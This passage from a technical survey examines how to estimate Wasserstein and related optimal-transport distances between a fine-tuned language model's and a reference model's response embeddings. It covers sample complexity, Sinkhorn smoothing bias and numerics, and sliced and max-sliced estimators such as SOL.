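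When the two distributions differ in complexity, the simpler one determines how fast the estimation error falls. Hundrieser, Staudt and Munk (2022) prove this in *Empirical Optimal Transport between Different Measures Adapts to Lower Complexity* and call it lower complexity adaptation. If one distribution has finitely many outcomes, the error falls as n^(−1/2), whatever the other is. This happens because the two functions in the dual form determine each other, so if the possible functions on the simpler side are easy to approximate, those on the other side are too.

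This makes it easier to measure the distance to a policy that has narrowed to a few answers, as in the sphere example, where the estimate for the constant policy was correct. It does not help when the policy stays as varied as the reference. If a developer replaced the reference with a fixed list of k stored responses, the distance from the policy to that list would be easy to estimate, but the list would be about k^(−1/s) away from the reference, and a penalty based on it would favour a policy that repeats the stored responses.

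Separation between the distributions reduces the number of samples needed to estimate W2, but not W1. Hundrieser and colleagues cite earlier results that the error of the plug-in W2 estimate falls as n^(−2/d) in five or more dimensions when the distributions are a fixed distance apart. At d = 20, halving the error then takes about a thousand times as many samples instead of a million. For general Wp the rate is n^(−min(p, 2)/d), so for W1 it is still n^(−1/d). The bound on the W2 error is inversely proportional to the true distance, so the advantage disappears as the policy approaches the reference.

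Niles-Weed and Rigollet study the case where two complex distributions differ in only a few directions. In their spiked transport model, each embedding is the sum of two independent parts. The first lies in a k-dimensional subspace and its distribution may differ between the models, while the second has the same distribution in both. For example, training might make every answer more formal, whatever its topic. Their estimator projects both samples onto every possible k-dimensional subspace and takes the largest resulting W1 or W2. The error is a multiple of the rate for k dimensions plus √(d log n / n), where d is the full number of coordinates, so the required number of samples grows roughly in proportion to d instead of exponentially. If the second part's distribution differs slightly between the models, the largest projected distance is off by at most the distance between those two distributions.

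The difficulty is finding the right subspace. Niles-Weed and Rigollet conjecture that no efficient algorithm can exploit this structure in general. As evidence, they prove that statistical-query algorithms, which access the data only through approximate averages of chosen functions, need a number of queries that grows exponentially with d. This holds even if each average is as accurate as one from exponentially many samples. The bound applies only to this class of algorithms, and it concerns the hardest cases. A developer who already suspects a particular change, such as a change in tone, can project the data onto a corresponding direction without searching for one.

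### What measured text dimensions imply

Tsukagoshi and Sasano (2025) measured the intrinsic dimension of text embeddings in *Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings*. They embedded 10,000 texts from English Wikipedia with encoders that take an instruction along with the text, such as to embed for clustering or for judging similarity. They used TwoNN, which estimates dimension from the ratio of each point's distances to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. The higher the dimension, the closer this ratio is to 1.

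The measured dimensions ranged from 11 to 81, far below the 1,024 to 4,096 coordinates of the largest encoders. The table applies the n^(−1/d) rate to four of these measured dimensions.

| Encoder and instruction | Coordinates | Intrinsic dimension | Samples needed to halve the noise floor | Noise floor at n = 1,000,000, relative to n = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gte-Qwen2, clustering | 3,584 | 10.8 | 1,800 times as many | 53% |
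| gte-Qwen2, classification | 3,584 | 22.0 | 4 million times as many | 73% |
| gte-Qwen2, similarity | 3,584 | 38.5 | 4 × 10^11 times as many | 84% |
| SFR-Embedding-2, search query | 4,096 | 81.4 | 3 × 10^24 times as many | 92% |

Even in the best of these cases, a thousandfold increase in samples only about halves the noise floor. If the embeddings were spread evenly over a unit sphere whose surface has the measured dimension, lowering the noise floor to 0.1 would take about 10^12 samples for dimension 11 and 10^39 for dimension 38. Real embeddings are less evenly spread, which lowers the floor, but not enough to make a target like 0.1 practical for a varied collection of texts.

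The instruction given to the encoder affects the embeddings' intrinsic dimension as much as the choice of encoder does. With gte-Qwen2, the dimension is more than three times as high for similarity as for clustering. Tsukagoshi and Sasano find that embeddings for classification and clustering are highly redundant. Keeping only 8 of gte-Qwen2's 3,584 coordinates hardly affected its classification results, while such cuts hurt similarity and search more because those tasks depend on finer distinctions. A developer can therefore make the distance easier to estimate by choosing a coarser embedding, but the penalty will then miss finer changes in meaning.

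These figures describe mostly unrelated texts. The responses to a single prompt may have a much lower dimension, especially if they form clusters. The estimated dimension also depends on the method. *Unveiling Intrinsic Dimension of Texts* (2025), which studies the dimension of individual texts, reports that two other common estimators give similar results, which differ substantially from those of TwoNN.

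A more direct approach is to measure how fast the noise floor falls on the responses in question. *Intrinsic Dimension Estimation Using Wasserstein Distances* (2021) uses this idea to estimate dimension, and *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (2025) explains the method. One computes the distance between two samples from the same distribution, then repeats this with samples α times as large. If the noise floor falls from a to b, the dimension is about ln α / ln(a/b). For example, if doubling the sample lowers the floor from 0.50 to 0.48, the dimension is about 17. Small errors change the result considerably (0.47 would give 11, and 0.49 would give 34), so one has to average many repetitions. *Geometry-Aware Optimal Transport* (2026) avoids the slow matching step by estimating, in time proportional to n, how well a set of n points can represent the distribution.

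### Subtracting the noise floor

If more samples can't remove the noise floor, a developer can try to subtract it. The developer can measure the floor by splitting stored reference responses into two sets and computing the distance between them. Papp and Sherlock analyse this correction for W2. They take the squared plug-in distance between the policy's sample and a reference sample, and subtract the squared plug-in distance between two reference samples. The result is zero on average when the two models are identical, and it is correct on average, at any sample size, when the distributions differ only by a shift in the mean.

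The correction fails when the policy is less varied than the reference. With one response from each model, the corrected value is on average

squared distance between the means + policy variance − reference variance.

Suppose the policy always gives the same answer, and its embedding is the mean of the reference embeddings. The true squared W2 is then the reference variance, but the corrected estimate is the negative of that variance. Used as a penalty, the estimate would still reward the policy for losing all its variety. Larger samples reduce this error only as slowly as they reduce the noise floor. Papp and Sherlock prove that the corrected value is on average at least the true one if the policy is more spread out than the reference, meaning that the best transport map from policy to reference never moves two points further apart. They expect that this condition usually can't be checked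 in practice.

Subtracting the distances without squaring them gives a value that is, on average, no larger than the true distance, whatever the shapes of the distributions. This follows from the triangle inequality and also holds for W1, but the bound can be very loose. In the sphere example with 1,000 samples, the bound for the constant policy is at most about 0.07, although the true distance is 1.41.

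*Minibatch optimal transport distances; analysis and applications* (2021) averages plug-in distances over many small batches and subtracts the corresponding averages within each distribution. The paper gives counterexamples showing that this corrected loss can also be negative, but in its experiments the loss always stayed positive and worked better than the uncorrected version.

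## Solving a smoothed transport problem with Sinkhorn iterations

The plug-in estimate is slow to compute and needs too many samples. Sinkhorn estimators address both difficulties by solving an easier version of the transport problem, with an added term that favours spread-out plans. The weight of that term, the smoothing strength ε, determines how far the answer departs from the Wasserstein distance. Chewi and colleagues credit Marco Cuturi with bringing the method into machine learning in 2013.

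### The smoothed problem and its solution

Let a_i be the probability of outcome i under the policy, b_j the probability of outcome j under the reference, and C_ij the ground cost between them. The rows of a transport plan P then sum to the a_i and its columns to the b_j. The smoothed, or entropy-regularised, problem is to find the plan that minimises

Σ P_ij C_ij + ε Σ P_ij log( P_ij / (a_i b_j) ).

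The first sum is the plan's expected ground cost. The second is the KL divergence between the plan and the independent plan a_i b_j, which pairs outcomes at random. This divergence is zero when the two plans are the same and grows as the pairing becomes more specific. With n responses from each model, a one-to-one pairing has P_ij = 1/n for each matched pair, where the independent plan has 1/n², so its KL divergence is log n. Increasing ε moves the optimal plan from the pairing with the lowest expected ground cost towards random pairing.

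To derive the solution, attach a multiplier f_i to each row constraint and g_j to each column constraint, and set the derivative with respect to P_ij to zero. Up to a constant that the multipliers absorb, this gives C_ij + ε log(P_ij / (a_i b_j)) = f_i + g_j, and hence

P_ij = a_i b_j exp((f_i + g_j − C_ij)/ε) = u_i K_ij v_j,

where K_ij = exp(−C_ij/ε), u_i = a_i exp(f_i/ε) and v_j = b_j exp(g_j/ε). The multipliers f and g are the dual potentials of the smoothed problem. The n² entries of the plan now depend on only 2n unknown numbers, the two scaling vectors u and v. Chewi and colleagues also prove the converse: any plan of this form with the right row and column sums is optimal.

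### Scaling rows and columns in turn

Sinkhorn's algorithm finds u and v by correcting the row sums and the column sums alternately:

1. Compute K from the ground costs and set every v_j to 1.
2. Set u_i = a_i / Σ_j K_ij v_j. All row sums are now correct.
3. Set v_j = b_j / Σ_i K_ij u_i. All column sums are now correct, but the row sums have shifted.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the row sums are close enough to the a_i.
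5. Compute P_ij = u_i K_ij v_j and return Σ P_ij C_ij.

Each iteration multiplies an n × n table by a vector twice, which takes about 2n² multiplications. With 1,000 responses from each model, a graphics card does these 2 million multiplications almost instantly. *Sample Complexity of Sinkhorn Divergences* (Genevay, Chizat and colleagues, 2018) gives the total number of operations as order n², compared with n³ log n for exact transport. This comparison treats the number of iterations as fixed. The table of n² costs still has to fit in memory.

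A sensible rule is to stop when the sum of the absolute differences between the row sums and the a_i falls below a tolerance. Half of that sum is the probability in the wrong row, and moving it to the right one has a transport cost of at most that amount times the largest ground cost. The tolerance should therefore be well below the smallest distance that matters. Genevay, Peyré and Cuturi (2017), in *Learning Generative Models with Sinkhorn Divergences*, instead run a fixed number of iterations and use the resulting plan. This is convenient in training code but doesn't guarantee that the row sums are right.

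### Smoothing bias in a two-point example

In the earlier example, two identical models answer "yes" or "no" with probability 0.5 each, and the answers are a distance of 1 apart. K then has 1 on the diagonal and q = exp(−1/ε) off it. Step 2 gives u = 0.5/(1 + q) for both answers and step 3 leaves v at 1, so the algorithm finishes after one iteration. The plan keeps 0.5/(1 + q) of the probability on each answer and moves 0.5q/(1 + q) from each answer to the other, so its expected cost is q/(1 + q). The true distance is 0, but this cost is 0.27 at ε = 1 and 0.00005 at ε = 0.1.

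Including the entropy term makes the bias larger. The minimum of the whole objective is ε log(2/(1 + q)), which is 0.38 at ε = 1 and 0.069 at ε = 0.1. The 2017 paper by Genevay and colleagues counts only the transport cost, while the 2018 paper includes the entropy term. At ε = 0.1 the value with the entropy term is about 1,500 times the transport cost alone, so a developer should check which one the software returns.

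The Sinkhorn divergence corrects for the bias by subtracting what each distribution costs when transported to itself:

smoothed cost(policy, reference) − ½ smoothed cost(policy, policy) − ½ smoothed cost(reference, reference).

If the two distributions are equal, the three costs are equal, so the divergence is zero for every ε. The 2017 paper defines its loss as twice this divergence, so its loss needs half the penalty weight β to give the same penalty.

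The correction isn't exact when the distributions differ. Suppose the policy always answers "yes". Then only one transport plan is possible, and its transport cost, 0.5, is the true distance. The cost of transporting the policy's distribution to itself is zero, but the same cost for the reference is positive, so subtracting half of it makes the result too small. The values in the table include the entropy term, except in the second column.

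| ε | Transport cost alone, identical models | Smoothed cost, identical models | Sinkhorn divergence, identical models | Sinkhorn divergence, policy always "yes" (true distance 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.475 | 0.488 | 0 | 0.256 |
| 1 | 0.269 | 0.380 | 0 | 0.310 |
| 0.1 | 0.00005 | 0.069 | 0 | 0.465 |
| 0.01 | 4 × 10^−44 | 0.007 | 0 | 0.497 |

As ε grows without limit, the plan becomes the independent one, and the divergence becomes the average cost between the models minus half the average cost within each model. Both Genevay papers identify this limit as a maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a type of distance that can be computed directly from averages over pairs. The ground cost determines which differences the limit can detect. If the cost is the distance between embeddings, the limit is half the energy distance, which is zero only for equal distributions. If the cost is the squared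 distance, the limit is just the squared distance between the means.

Squared costs with a large ε can therefore hide a loss of variety. Suppose the reference gives answers at −1 and 1 with equal probability, and the policy always answers at 0. The squared W2 is 1, but the Sinkhorn divergence is 0.66 at ε = 1 and 0.10 at ε = 10.

For two samples of size n, the smoothed minimum exceeds the plug-in estimate by at most ε log n. The best one-to-one pairing gives the plug-in estimate plus an entropy term of ε log n, and the smoothed minimum cannot be higher than that. For n = 1,000, the bound is 0.07 at ε = 0.01 and 0.69 at ε = 0.1.

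For the distributions themselves, Genevay and colleagues prove in the 2018 paper that the excess is at most about 2εd log(1/ε) for small ε, where d is the number of dimensions. Their proof divides the space into small cubes and pairs outcomes at random within each pair of cubes. Smaller cubes reduce the extra transport cost but raise the entropy term, and a cube size proportional to ε balances the two. The bound is very loose in high dimensions. With 128 dimensions, embeddings at most 2 apart and ε = 0.1, the full formula gives a bound of 66, although no transport cost is larger than 2. The bound falls to 0.1 only when ε is about 0.00004.

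The size of ε matters relative to the differences between costs, because adding a constant to every cost leaves the plan unchanged. In the earlier example of a sphere in 1,000 dimensions, the nearest of 1,000 reference responses was about 1.34 away and an average one was 1.41 away. At ε = 0.1, the entry of K for the nearest response is only exp(0.7) ≈ 2 times the entry for an average one. The plan is then close to random pairing, even though ε is far below every cost in the table.

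### Underflow and slow convergence at small ε

When the cost is 1 and ε = 0.01, the entry of K is exp(−100), or about 4 × 10^−44. 32-bit floating-point numbers lose precision below about 10^−38 and round to zero below about exp(−104). If a whole row of K rounds to zero, step 2 divides by zero. In the sphere example with 1,000 responses from each model, probably no pair is closer than 1.3, so every entry of K rounds to zero at ε = 0.01.

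The remedy is to store the potentials f and g in place of u and v, and to work with logarithms. The updates that Chewi and colleagues give become, for a general cost,

f_i = −ε log Σ_j b_j exp((g_j − C_ij)/ε),

g_j = −ε log Σ_i a_i exp((f_i − C_ij)/ε).

Before computing each sum, the code finds the largest exponent, subtracts it from all the exponents, and adds it back after taking the logarithm. The largest term is then exp(0) = 1 before weighting, so the sum cannot round to zero. Terms that still round to zero are too small to matter. Each iteration is slower because the code computes n² exponentials for every update instead of only multiplying.

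Working with logarithms doesn't reduce the number of iterations, which grows as ε shrinks. Suppose one model answers "yes" and "no" with probability 0.5 each, and the other with probabilities 0.4 and 0.6. The true distance is 0.1. Each iteration multiplies the ratio of v for "no" to v for "yes" by about 1.5. The ratio has to reach about 0.25 × exp(1/ε), which takes roughly 30 iterations at ε = 0.1, 250 at ε = 0.01 and 2,500 at ε = 0.001.

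Stopping too early can hide a real difference between the distributions. After 100 iterations at ε = 0.01, the transport cost in this example is about 10^−26 when it should be 0.1. The row sums are still 0.4 and 0.6 when they should both be 0.5, so checking them reveals the error. Checking the change in f may not, since f changes by only about 0.2ε per iteration. Xiang and colleagues avoid this problem by applying their tolerance to the logarithm of u, which is not multiplied by ε. Another common remedy is to start with a large ε and lower it in stages, reusing the potentials each time.

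### What a finite sample estimates well

Like the plug-in estimate, the smoothed cost between two samples is on average too high, as Chewi and colleagues show. But for a fixed ε its error falls as n^(−1/2) in any number of dimensions. A smoothed potential comes from an average over all outcomes, as the update for f shows, so it is less able than the plug-in estimate's scoring function to fit accidents of the sample. In the 2018 paper, Genevay and colleagues prove that its k-th derivatives are at most of order 1/ε^(k−1), whatever the two distributions are. The estimator therefore searches a much smaller set of functions, and the error is at most of order

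e^(κ/ε) / √n × (1 + 1/ε^⌊d/2⌋).

Here ⌊d/2⌋ is half the dimension, rounded down, and κ depends on the largest cost, the diameter of the data and how fast the cost can change. The better rate comes with large constants. At d = 128 and ε = 0.1, the last term alone is 10^64.

Later work removed the dependence on dimension. González-Sanz, Eckstein and Nutz (2025) recount in *Sparse Regularized Optimal Transport without Curse of Dimensionality* that researchers first improved the constants and extended the result to unbounded distributions with light tails. A different proof then covered any bounded cost, smooth or not, with bias and mean squared error of order 1/n and constants that do not depend on d. Covering non-smooth costs matters for text because the plain distance between embeddings is not smooth where two embeddings coincide.

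The bound on sampling bias still grows steeply as ε shrinks. For squared distances within a region of diameter 1, the proof by Chewi and colleagues gives a bound of 2ε e^(7/ε)/n with n samples. Reducing this bound to 0.02 takes 100,000 samples at ε = 1 and more than 10^31 at ε = 0.1.

Actual errors can be far smaller than these bounds. The experiments in the 2018 paper measured the noise floor of the Sinkhorn divergence by comparing two independent samples from the same distribution, 300 times per setting. For uniform distributions on a cube with squared distances as the cost, the error fell at a similar rate in every dimension when ε was at least 1. At smaller ε, it fell more slowly in higher dimensions. Results varied less between repetitions at small ε, although the bound had suggested they would vary more.

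The spread is small because replacing one response changes only one row or column of the cost table, which carries 1/n of the probability. The smoothed cost therefore changes by at most the largest cost divided by n. For any ε, its standard deviation is at most the largest cost divided by √(2n), or 0.022 for costs up to 1 and n = 1,000. At small ε, the main concern is bias, as it is for the plug-in estimate.

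The self-comparison in the Sinkhorn divergence doesn't remove this bias, because in a finite sample every response can pair with itself at zero distance. In the sphere example, nearly all distances between different responses are about 1.41, so the sample's smoothed cost to itself is about ε log(n / (1 + (n − 1)e^(−1.41/ε))). We can use this formula to approximate Sinkhorn divergences for n = 1,000.

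| ε | Perfect copy of the reference | Policy that always gives the same answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.32 | 1.38 |
| 0.1 | 0.72 | 1.07 |
| 0.2 | 0.15 | 0.79 |
| 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.71 |
| True W1 | 0 | 1.41 |

At ε = 0.01 the estimate hardly distinguishes a perfect copy from a policy that has lost all variety. At ε = 0.5 it separates them clearly, but the estimate for the second policy is only half the true W1. Here, 1,000 samples give a good estimate of the smoothed quantity, which is close to half the energy distance. This quantity can serve as a penalty, but it lacks W1's guarantee for every smoothly varying measure of quality.

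In general, no choice of ε avoids this problem. If ε could shrink quickly without raising the sampling error, the smoothed cost would estimate W1 faster than the lower bounds of Liang and of Niles-Weed and Rigollet allow. del Barrio and colleagues point out that one can build confidence intervals for the smoothed cost in any dimension, but these intervals cover the smoothed cost at the chosen ε and may well exclude W1. When the probabilities are known exactly, as in a token-level penalty, the plan has no sampling error and only the smoothing bias remains.

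### Sparse alternatives to the entropy term

The entropic plan moves some probability between every pair of outcomes, however far apart, whereas an exact plan usually uses few pairs. Replacing the KL divergence in the objective with a less smooth one, such as a power of the ratio P_ij/(a_i b_j), produces plans with many exact zeros. Earlier theory suggested that this would bring back the curse of dimensionality, because the only previous bound on the sampling error weakened to n^(−2/d) for a penalty of limited smoothness in five or more dimensions.

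González-Sanz and colleagues prove that the bound was far too loose. For a broad class of penalties, the error in the estimated optimal cost falls as n^(−1/2) in any dimension. They also derive the limiting distributions of the cost, the plan and the potentials. Their results require bounded data, at least one distribution with connected support, a continuously differentiable ground cost, and a penalty whose convex conjugate has two continuous derivatives. Power penalties with an exponent between 1 and 2 meet the last condition, but the popular quadratic penalty does not, because the second derivative of its conjugate jumps at zero.

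The connectedness condition fits text poorly, because text embeddings are separate points and often form separate clusters. The result is also asymptotic, so it doesn't give the number of responses needed at a particular ε, and it concerns the regularised cost, not W1. Sparse penalties avoid the exponentially small entries that cause numerical trouble at small ε, but the simple divisions in steps 2 and 3 no longer work, so the code has to solve an equation for each row and column.

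### ε and n in language-model studies

Xiang and colleagues, whose OTROPE method reweights human-rated responses to match a newer model's, describe their settings more fully. They divide all costs by the largest one and set ε between 0.05 and 0.10. They write ε as λ, but other papers use λ for 1/ε, so copying a value without checking the formula can give the wrong ε. Their main experiments use 1,400 to 1,600 rated responses and between about 500 and 1,100 responses from the newer model. They reduce the embeddings from 2,048 coordinates to 128 and allow up to 2,000 Sinkhorn iterations. In the two-point example, that many iterations is ample for an ε in this range.

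These settings smooth fairly strongly. With about 1,000 responses from the newer model, the ceiling ε log n is 0.35 at ε = 0.05 and 0.69 at ε = 0.10, on a scale where the largest cost is 1. Xiang and colleagues estimate that their embeddings have an intrinsic dimension of 24 to 29, so exact transport would have a high noise floor at this sample size. Their convergence theorem is for exact transport, but their experiments use the smoothed version.

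OTROPE minimises the smoothed plan's transport cost without subtracting any self-cost. Under heavy smoothing, this favours rated examples near the centre of the newer model's responses, and in the limit of random pairing all the weight would go to the most central example. The final results were still fairly stable across values of ε. With 1,600 rated responses from the Chatbot Arena dataset and GPT-4 as the newer model, the average error in GPT-4's estimated win rate was 0.054 at ε = 0.05, 0.042 at ε = 0.08 and 0.049 at ε = 0.10. This is evidence that the choice of ε within that range matters little for estimating a win rate, but a distance can change substantially even when the win rate barely changes.

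The study of synthetic biographies in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* uses squared distances between embeddings and a standard software library, but its description of the distance omits the value of ε. Its entropy term, Σ P_ij (log P_ij − 1), gives the same plan but lowers the objective by ε(log(nm) + 1), where n and m are the two sample sizes. For the identical two-point models at ε = 0.1, the objective is −0.17, so the formula takes the square root of a negative number. Software that returns only the transport cost avoids this problem.

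The missing self-cost also leaves a second possible explanation for the study's results. At sampling temperatures of 0.3 and 0.6, the generated continuations were closer to the opening words of the biographies than human continuations were, and the paper concludes that the model stays too close to its prompt. But with squared distances and strong smoothing, the cost approaches the squared distance between the means plus both variances, so less varied text appears closer to everything. The low-temperature text did have a less varied vocabulary. Subtracting each set's self-cost would help to separate the two explanations.

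## Averaging one-dimensional comparisons with sliced Wasserstein

Sinkhorn estimators make the transport problem easier by smoothing it. Sliced estimators instead project the distributions onto many lines, solve the unsmoothed problem on each line by sorting, and average the results.

### Transport on a line

Suppose two policy responses project to 0 and 3 on a line, and two reference responses project to 1 and 5. Pairing them in order moves the policy points by 1 and 2, a total of 3, while the crossed pairing moves them by 5 and 2, a total of 7. Uncrossing two pairs never raises the total cost if the cost is the distance, its square or any other convex function of the difference. Repeating this until no pairs cross gives the sorted pairing, which is therefore optimal. With n responses from each model, W1 is the average gap between the k-th smallest policy value and the k-th smallest reference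 value, and W2 is the square root of the average squared gap.

If the sample sizes differ, the same rule applies to quantile functions. A quantile function gives the value below which a given share of the responses lies. According to *An Introduction to Sliced Optimal Transport* (2025), the calculation takes O(n log n) time and O(n) memory, because it needs no table of pairwise costs. For a million responses from each model, the two lists fill 8 megabytes, compared with about 4 terabytes for the table an exact solver uses.

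### Draw, project, sort, average

To estimate the sliced W2 between two sets of embeddings with d coordinates:

1. Draw L random directions. For each one, draw d independent standard normal numbers and divide the resulting vector by its length.
2. Project every embedding onto each direction by taking the inner product.
3. For each direction, sort the policy's values and the reference's values.
4. Average the squared gaps between values of the same rank.
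5. Average over the L directions and take the square root.

The sliced distance itself is the average over all directions. Like W2, it is zero only if the two distributions are equal, because the projections onto all lines together determine a distribution.

*Hierarchical Sliced Wasserstein Distance* (2022) points out that projection takes far more computation than sorting. With GPT-2 Large's 1,280 coordinates, projecting a response onto one direction takes 1,280 multiplications, while sorting 1,000 responses takes about 10 comparisons per response.

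### Errors from samples and errors from directions

The estimate has one error from using finitely many responses and another from using finitely many directions. *Statistical, Robustness, and Computational Guarantees for Sliced Wasserstein Distances* (Nietert, Sadhu and colleagues, 2022) bounds these errors separately.

For bounded embeddings, the error in the squared sliced W2 falls as n^(−1/2) in any number of dimensions. Taking the square root slows this rate when the true distance is near zero. For example, with 100 answers from each of the two identical models that answer "yes" or "no", W1 and the squared W2 both average 0.056 on the line through the two answers, but W2 averages about 0.22. With 400 answers from each model, the first two values halve, but W2 falls only to 0.16. The noise floor of W2 therefore falls as n^(−1/4) in this example. Nietert and colleagues prove a faster rate,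 √(log n / n), for log-concave distributions, a class of single-peaked distributions that includes the Gaussian. Responses that form separate clusters are not log-concave.

Using more directions reduces the second error. *Slicing Wasserstein Over Wasserstein Via Functional Optimal Transport* (2025) bounds the error in the squared distance by the standard deviation of the squared one-dimensional distances across directions, divided by √L, where L is the number of directions. If the policy's embeddings are a shifted copy of the reference's, that standard deviation is about √2 times the average, so the relative error is at most about 14% with 100 directions and 4.5% with 1,000. Nietert and colleagues find that the error from directions can also shrink as the dimension d grows, in proportion to 1/√(Ld). However, this is the absolute error, and the distance also shrinks with dimension.

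### Why the value shrinks with dimension

If training shifts every embedding by the same vector of length δ, W2 is δ. Projecting onto a line multiplies the shift by the cosine of the angle between the vector and the line. The squared cosine averages 1/d over random directions, so the sliced W2 is δ/√d, or about 0.028δ at d = 1,280. A penalty weight β chosen for W2 would therefore be about 36 times too small for the sliced distance.

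Multiplying the sliced distance by √d corrects for this. The rescaled distance equals W2 when one distribution is a shifted copy of the other, and it never exceeds W2. The bound holds because projecting the optimal transport plan onto any line gives a valid plan between the projected distributions, and the squared cost of these projected plans, averaged over all directions, is 1/d of the original.

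Rescaling also multiplies the noise. Suppose all 1,280 coordinates are independent and normal with standard deviation 1, and we sample 1,000 responses from each model. The noise floor of the rescaled distance is then about 2.8. If the policy shifts one coordinate by a full standard deviation, the true W2 is 1, but the estimate rises only from 2.8 to 3.0.

### Changes that random directions barely register

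A shift in a few coordinates is hard to detect on any single random line, but it still contributes its full δ² to the rescaled average of squares. A change in the distribution's shape may contribute almost nothing. Suppose the first coordinate is standard normal under the reference, and either −1 or 1 with equal probability under the policy. The mean and variance are unchanged, and W2 is 0.64. A random line mixes the first coordinate with 1,279 others, and the sum is so close to normal under both models that the rescaled sliced distance is below 0.0001. A policy would make this kind of change if it replaced a range of moderate opinions with two opposite ones.

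The same effect can hide a loss of variety. In the earlier example, the reference's embeddings are spread evenly over a unit sphere in 1,000 dimensions. A policy could instead have only 2,000 equally likely answers, with embeddings at the two points where each coordinate axis meets the sphere. These embeddings would have the same mean and covariance as the reference's. The table gives approximate values for 1,000 responses from each model.

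| Policy | True W2 | Plug-in estimate | Rescaled sliced W2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect copy of the reference | 0 | 1.34 to 1.41 | 0.08 |
| Always the same answer | 1.41 | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| 2,000 answers on the axes | 1.3 | 1.34 to 1.41 | 0.09 |

The sliced distance separates the first two policies far better than the plug-in estimate does, and it would still do so with 16 responses from each model, when its noise floor is about 0.5. But it gives the third policy nearly the same distance as the perfect copy. In high dimensions, a random projection mostly reflects the mean and covariance, so the sliced distance has a low noise floor but loses sensitivity to other differences between the distributions.

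### Choosing the directions

*Max-Sliced Wasserstein Distance and its use for GANs* (2019) calls the need for many random directions "projection complexity" and proposes using only the direction with the largest distance. If two distributions differ by a shift of length δ, their max-sliced distance is δ in any dimension, with no rescaling. For the policy that splits the first coordinate in two, it is the full 0.64. The max-sliced distance is the one-dimensional case of the estimator that Niles-Weed and Rigollet use for their spiked transport model.

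The maximum is more sensitive to sampling noise. *Statistical and Computational Guarantees of Kernel Max-Sliced Wasserstein Distances* (2024) lists the same n^(−1/2) rate for the average and the maximum, but the constants differ. For log-concave distributions, Nietert and colleagues bound the error of the max-sliced W1 by a term of order √(k log n / n), where k is the number of dimensions in which the data vary. With 1,000 responses from each of two identical models and 1,280 independent coordinates of standard deviation 1, the sample means are √(2 × 1,280/1,000) = 1.6 apart. The maximum covers every direction, including the one between the two means, so the noise floor is at least 1.6, which is larger than a real shift of one standard deviation.

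Finding the maximum is also a non-convex problem. The usual method starts from some direction, sorts the projections, adjusts the direction to widen the gaps, and repeats. *Markovian Sliced Wasserstein Distances* (2023) states that T such steps take T times as much computation as one ordinary direction. Nietert and colleagues prove that the method approaches a point where small adjustments no longer help, but that point may be only a local maximum, in which case the estimate is too low. Guaranteeing the global maximum takes a number of evaluations that grows exponentially with d. *Adjusted Wasserstein distances for bridging empirical and true distributions* (2026) reports large numerical improvements from a small change to the max-sliced distance, but identifies no theoretical property that explains them.

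A small max-sliced W1 also gives a weaker guarantee than a small W1. It limits the shift in any smoothly varying score that depends on a single projection of the embedding, but quality may depend on several projections at once.

Other methods lie between the average and the maximum. *Energy-Based Sliced Wasserstein Distance* (2023) describes distributional slicing, which learns a probability distribution over directions by maximising the expected distance. If that distribution concentrates on one direction, the result is the max-sliced distance. The paper's own method avoids this optimisation by giving more weight to directions with larger distances.

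In *Constrained Sliced Wasserstein Embedding*, NaderiAlizadeh, Salehi and colleagues (2025) train the directions using a different criterion. They take the pairing found on a line and compute its transport cost in the full space, which is never below the W2 between the two samples. They train the directions to keep this cost low, so that the sorted pairing is also a reasonable match for the original embeddings. They tested the method by pooling features of images, point clouds and proteins, so its value for comparing texts is unknown. All learned directions fit a particular pair of distributions, so a developer would have to update them as the policy changes.

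### SOL and its two rounds of slicing

Kornhardt and colleagues apply slicing to text with their SOL distance. SOL keeps each text as a cloud of hidden states, so it needs one round of slicing to reduce a cloud to a curve and a second to reduce the curve to a number:

1. Run each text through a fixed encoder and keep the hidden states at all token positions.
2. Draw a random direction, project each text's hidden states onto it and sort them. The sorted values form the text's quantile function on that line.
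3. Draw a random smooth function on the interval from 0 to 1, multiply it by the quantile function and average the product. Each text is now a single number.
4. Sort the numbers from each set of texts, pair them by rank and average the squared gaps.
5. Average over all combinations of directions and functions, multiply by d and take the square root.

If the random function in step 3 were constant, the resulting number would be the projection of the text's mean hidden state. With other functions, the number depends on how the states are spread. In the earlier example, one text has states −1 and 1, and the other has states 0 and 0. A constant function gives 0 for both texts, but a function that is −1 on the first half of the interval and 1 on the second half gives 1 for the first text and 0 for the other.

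By default, SOL uses 5,000 texts from each source, 1,024 directions and 1,024 functions. For the larger encoder Dream-7B, it uses 8,192 directions and 8,192 functions. SOL combines every direction with every function, which gives about a million combinations by default and 67 million for Dream-7B. But the combinations are not independent, and the error depends separately on the number of directions and the number of functions.

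Kornhardt and colleagues bound the expected error before the final multiplication by √d. Their bound has a sampling term of order n^(−1/4) and a slicing term of order L^(−1/4), where L is the number of directions and of functions. The slicing term improves to order L^(−1/2) when the true distance is well above zero. The sampling rate cannot improve in general, for the same reason as in the yes-or-no example. Halving the sampling term takes 16 times as many texts, but its rate does not depend on d.

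The bound's constants are too large for it to be useful at practical sample sizes. If the hidden states lie within a ball of radius R, the sampling term for GPT-2 Large with 5,000 texts is about 12R after multiplication by √d, but SOL can never exceed 2R. The evidence for using 5,000 texts therefore comes from experiments. The estimate was already stable at about 1,024 directions and functions, and the choice of texts caused more variation than the choice of directions up to roughly 5,000 texts.

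On one graphics card, the slicing took about 1 second with 1,024 directions and functions and 19 seconds with 8,192. Generating the texts and computing their hidden states takes much longer.

### What SOL measured

Kornhardt and colleagues compared held-out web pages with texts from many language models, including several diffusion models, which produce a text by repeatedly refining many positions at once. The table shows SOL for some of the models, with two encoders.

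| Texts compared with real web text | SOL, Dream-7B | SOL, GPT-2 Large |
|---|---|---|
| Other real web text | 2.07 | 0.20 |
| Soft-Masked (diffusion, ReMDM sampler) | 19.0 | 0.61 |
| Autoregressive model, temperature 1 | 22.2 | 1.06 |
| LDDM-U (diffusion) | 24.2 | 1.01 |
| FMLM (one generation step) | 79.0 | 6.86 |

The first row is the noise floor. Each model's distance is well above it, so 5,000 texts are enough to compare models like these with real text. The distance between a policy and a reference it stays close to could be much smaller, and hard to distinguish from the noise floor. The ranking also depends on the encoder. LDDM-U does slightly better than the autoregressive model when the encoder is GPT-2 Large, but worse when it is Dream-7B.

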